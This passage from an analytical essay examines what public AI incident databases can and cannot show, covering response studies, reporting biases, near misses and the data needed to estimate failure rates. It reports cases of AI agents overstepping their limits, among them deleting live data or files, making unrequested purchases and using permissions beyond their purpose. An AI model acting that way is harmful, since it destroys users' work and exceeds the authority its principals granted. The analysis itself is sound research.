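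Early reports are especially likely to exaggerate permanent loss, because owners may recover their data after the story appears, as Lemkin and PocketOS did. The OECD's *AIM*, an automated monitor of AI news, still lists a 2026 incident in which Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, although he later recovered the files. That is reasonable for a list of things that went wrong, but a count of irreversible losses would have to exclude it.

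### What organisations reportedly do afterwards

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 9,705 entries from three public collections for responses to incidents. The model found responses in 6,902 entries, and the researchers sorted 6,893 of these into 32 types. Investigations were the most common response, appearing in about a third of the classified entries. Restrictions on a system or its use appeared in about a fifth to a quarter, depending on the collection, and denial or avoidance in about 4%.

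A reported response does not prove that anyone corrected the problem. The researchers counted both announced plans and completed actions as responses, and they did not check whether they worked. CNET, a technology news site, told staff that it would stop using AI to write articles, but a month later it was reportedly preparing to start again. Even a completed response may leave the original harm in place, as when a company switches off a faulty chatbot but does not repay the customers it misled.

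The study also used only one article per entry, normally the first one linked, which may have been published before anyone knew whether a remedy worked. Journalists cover lawsuits and fines more readily than internal repairs, so a database that engineers restored may never appear. Denial is probably undercounted too, because a company that says nothing gives journalists little to report.

Assigning the labels also takes judgement. Two people who classified the responses in 300 entries chose exactly the same set of labels for only 81. The language model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other, but this comparison tests consistency, not whether the responses happened.

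### More entries do not mean more danger

The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, and 148 between May and July. Part of the increase came from a decision to search older local news. Atherton explains in the August *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo prompted the search. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. The February to April batch also included Croatian deepfakes from 2023 and 2024, according to the AI Incident Database (2026).

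Most of the entries also have little to do with people accepting AI output unchecked or with automated actions that can't be reversed. Just over half of the 148 concern scams, political manipulation, sexual images, or harm to privacy and reputation. Another 19 concern errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records, and 11 concern agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The database's total could therefore double because of deepfake scams even if these two patterns became rarer.

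The OECD monitor is broader still. In November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, a hazard being something that could plausibly lead to harm. Recent hazards included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and Norway's limits on new data centres. The OECD notes that incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This falling share doesn't show that the rate of harm is falling either, because the number of news stories about AI is a poor measure of how much people use it.

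Better classification would make these collections more useful, but experts disagree about basic features of an incident. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31 on a similar scale. With revised instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five classification schemes. But the researchers revised and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, and matching experts who disagree about severity doesn't show that the model is accurate.

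### Why the records cannot give a failure rate

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that an incident count mixes three things: how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and how often the harm gets reported. As a formula:

**Reported incidents = uses × harm per use × share reported**

Suppose that people use a system a million times in its first year, that one use in 10,000 causes harm, and that journalists report 10% of the cases. The public record gains ten incidents. The next year, people use it four million times, one use in 20,000 causes harm, and journalists report 15% of the cases. The record gains 30 incidents, three times as many as the year before, even though each use is half as risky.

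The share of failures that gets reported can rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports, but individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine.

A single entry in the AI Incident Database can also represent one person or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their estimate of the number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the 2025 entries described many people.

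The way cases become public can also create a false pattern. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records about AI agents, including security flaws that researchers found before anyone was hurt. Among generative systems that took an action, real harm occurred in 8% of the records where a person had to approve actions and 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. Kumar and colleagues reject this comparison as evidence about autonomy because the two groups contain different mixes of records. Only two records in the approval group describe attacks or accidental failures, compared with 33 in the autonomous group. The rest of the approval group consists of researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never have a victim.

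### Near misses and hindsight

Failures that people catch in time rarely become public, which makes checks and reversal look less effective than they are. Suppose that AI systems make 1,000 serious errors. Checks stop 900 of them, people reverse 80 of the remaining 100, and the last 20 become public. In every published case, no check stopped the error and nobody reversed it. The published cases would show the same pattern if checks had stopped only 100 of the 1,000 errors.

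Hindsight also makes missed checks seem obvious. Once people know that a reference is false, it seems that someone should have looked it up. People can then describe almost any harm as something that nobody checked or undid, so that description is a poor explanation.

An investigator could test the claim by asking what independent evidence was available at the time, whether anyone consulted it, and whether it would have revealed the error. Some cases fail this test. For example, checking the tax records behind a Robodebt demand would not have revealed the error, because the records were correct. The investigator could also ask whether there was a working way to reverse the system's actions and whether anyone tried it soon enough.

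Wang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by requiring evidence from the source reports for each label. They found unnoticed errors in only 22% of incidents, so they did not apply that label to everything. But some of their categories are very broad. The largest, with 261 incidents, covers agents that go beyond what the user asked. It includes both Operator's egg purchase and an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when asked for a more professional photo. Categories this broad would fit most new incidents, so the fact that the 23 missed cases needed no new categories is weaker evidence that the patterns recur.

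### Permissions, model error and human error

Poor permissions explain some agent failures more simply. Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents in which authority granted for one purpose spread to others, including 28 at high autonomy. Narrower access could have prevented the losses at Amazon and PocketOS, even without better checking or backups.

Permissions can't explain the invented references in Deloitte's report or the fake cases in court filings, because writing a false sentence requires no special access. They also overlap with irreversibility as a cause, since an agent with permission to delete backups as well as data can make a deletion impossible to undo.

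Ordinary model error is another rival explanation. Lawyers who failed to check a model's output would not have brought invented cases into court if the model had never produced any, and Charlotin credits better models for the recent fall in reported incidents. Yet the same patterns appeared at Knight Capital and in Robodebt, neither of which involved a language model. When a model does produce a false output, a lack of checking and reversal helps to explain why it causes lasting harm. Wang and colleagues argue that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how an organisation deploys it. This is plausible, but their incidents include no controlled comparison that holds the model and task constant.

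People may make the same mistakes at a similar rate, and this is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from the primary database while trying to repair a secondary one. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes had already been deleted. According to GitLab's post-mortem, the regular backups had been failing because of a software version mismatch, and the warning emails had not reached staff. The company restored a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier, but permanently lost some changes made after that, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

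No AI was involved, but the case closely resembles the deletion at PocketOS. In both, a person or an AI agent confused two environments, the damage took seconds, and the usual backups didn't help. This is good evidence that the lack of a way to undo actions is a general weakness of software operations. It can't show whether agents delete live data more or less often than engineers do, because that requires knowing how many comparable tasks each performed.

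Even a lower error rate could produce more losses. If an agent is one-tenth as likely as an engineer to delete the wrong database on each task but performs 50 times as many tasks, it will cause five times as many wrong deletions. A company needs the error rate per task to choose who should do a task, and the total number of wrong deletions to decide how many backups to keep.

Experiments on reliance, such as Shaw and Nave's, include people who work without AI, so they provide a better human baseline than incident records, which have no such comparison group.

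### Data that would settle the question

Incident records would be far more informative if they showed who checked an output and whether anyone tried to reverse the action. Wang and colleagues note that neither of their two sources records whether a checkpoint existed, how many actions followed the last human input, or whether the outcome could be undone. Kumar and colleagues did not analyze how well safety controls performed because too few sources described it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that public databases lack activity logs and details about the system and its tools.

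| Information to record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Number of comparable uses, including uneventful ones | How often failures occur |
| Who checked the output, and against what evidence | Whether a check was missing or simply failed |
| Errors caught before they took effect | How well checks work |
| Whether anyone tried reversal, how quickly, and with what result | Whether reversal was impossible, late or never attempted |
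| The system's permissions | Whether narrower access would have prevented the harm |
| Errors by people doing the same task without AI | Whether AI made failure more likely |

Much of this information exists only inside the organisations that use AI, so Srivastava and Sah recommend working with them to obtain audit data and near-miss records. Near-miss reports alone would not be enough. Kumar and colleagues note that even in aviation, which has a mature confidential reporting system run by NASA, voluntary reports cannot show how often problems occur.

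Estimating how often rare failures occur also requires a lot of data. If an agent completed 300,000 independent tasks without wrongly deleting live data, we could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one in 100,000 tasks. Few organisations could collect that much data alone, but a large AI developer or hosting company might.

Existing laws will fill only part of the gap. Mengesha and colleagues report that the EU AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but does not require authorities to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only severe events and a handful of leading developers. The researchers found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific reports as of May 2026. Australia has since announced a regulator that will mandate rapid incident reporting,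 according to the OECD monitor.

Mandatory reports would make the evidence depend less on which failures the press covers, but they would not show what would have happened with a better check or a longer deletion delay. A hosting company could test the effect of a longer delay by randomly assigning it to some customers and counting permanent losses in each group. If the company kept separate records of deletions by agents and by engineers with the same access, it could also compare their error rates.
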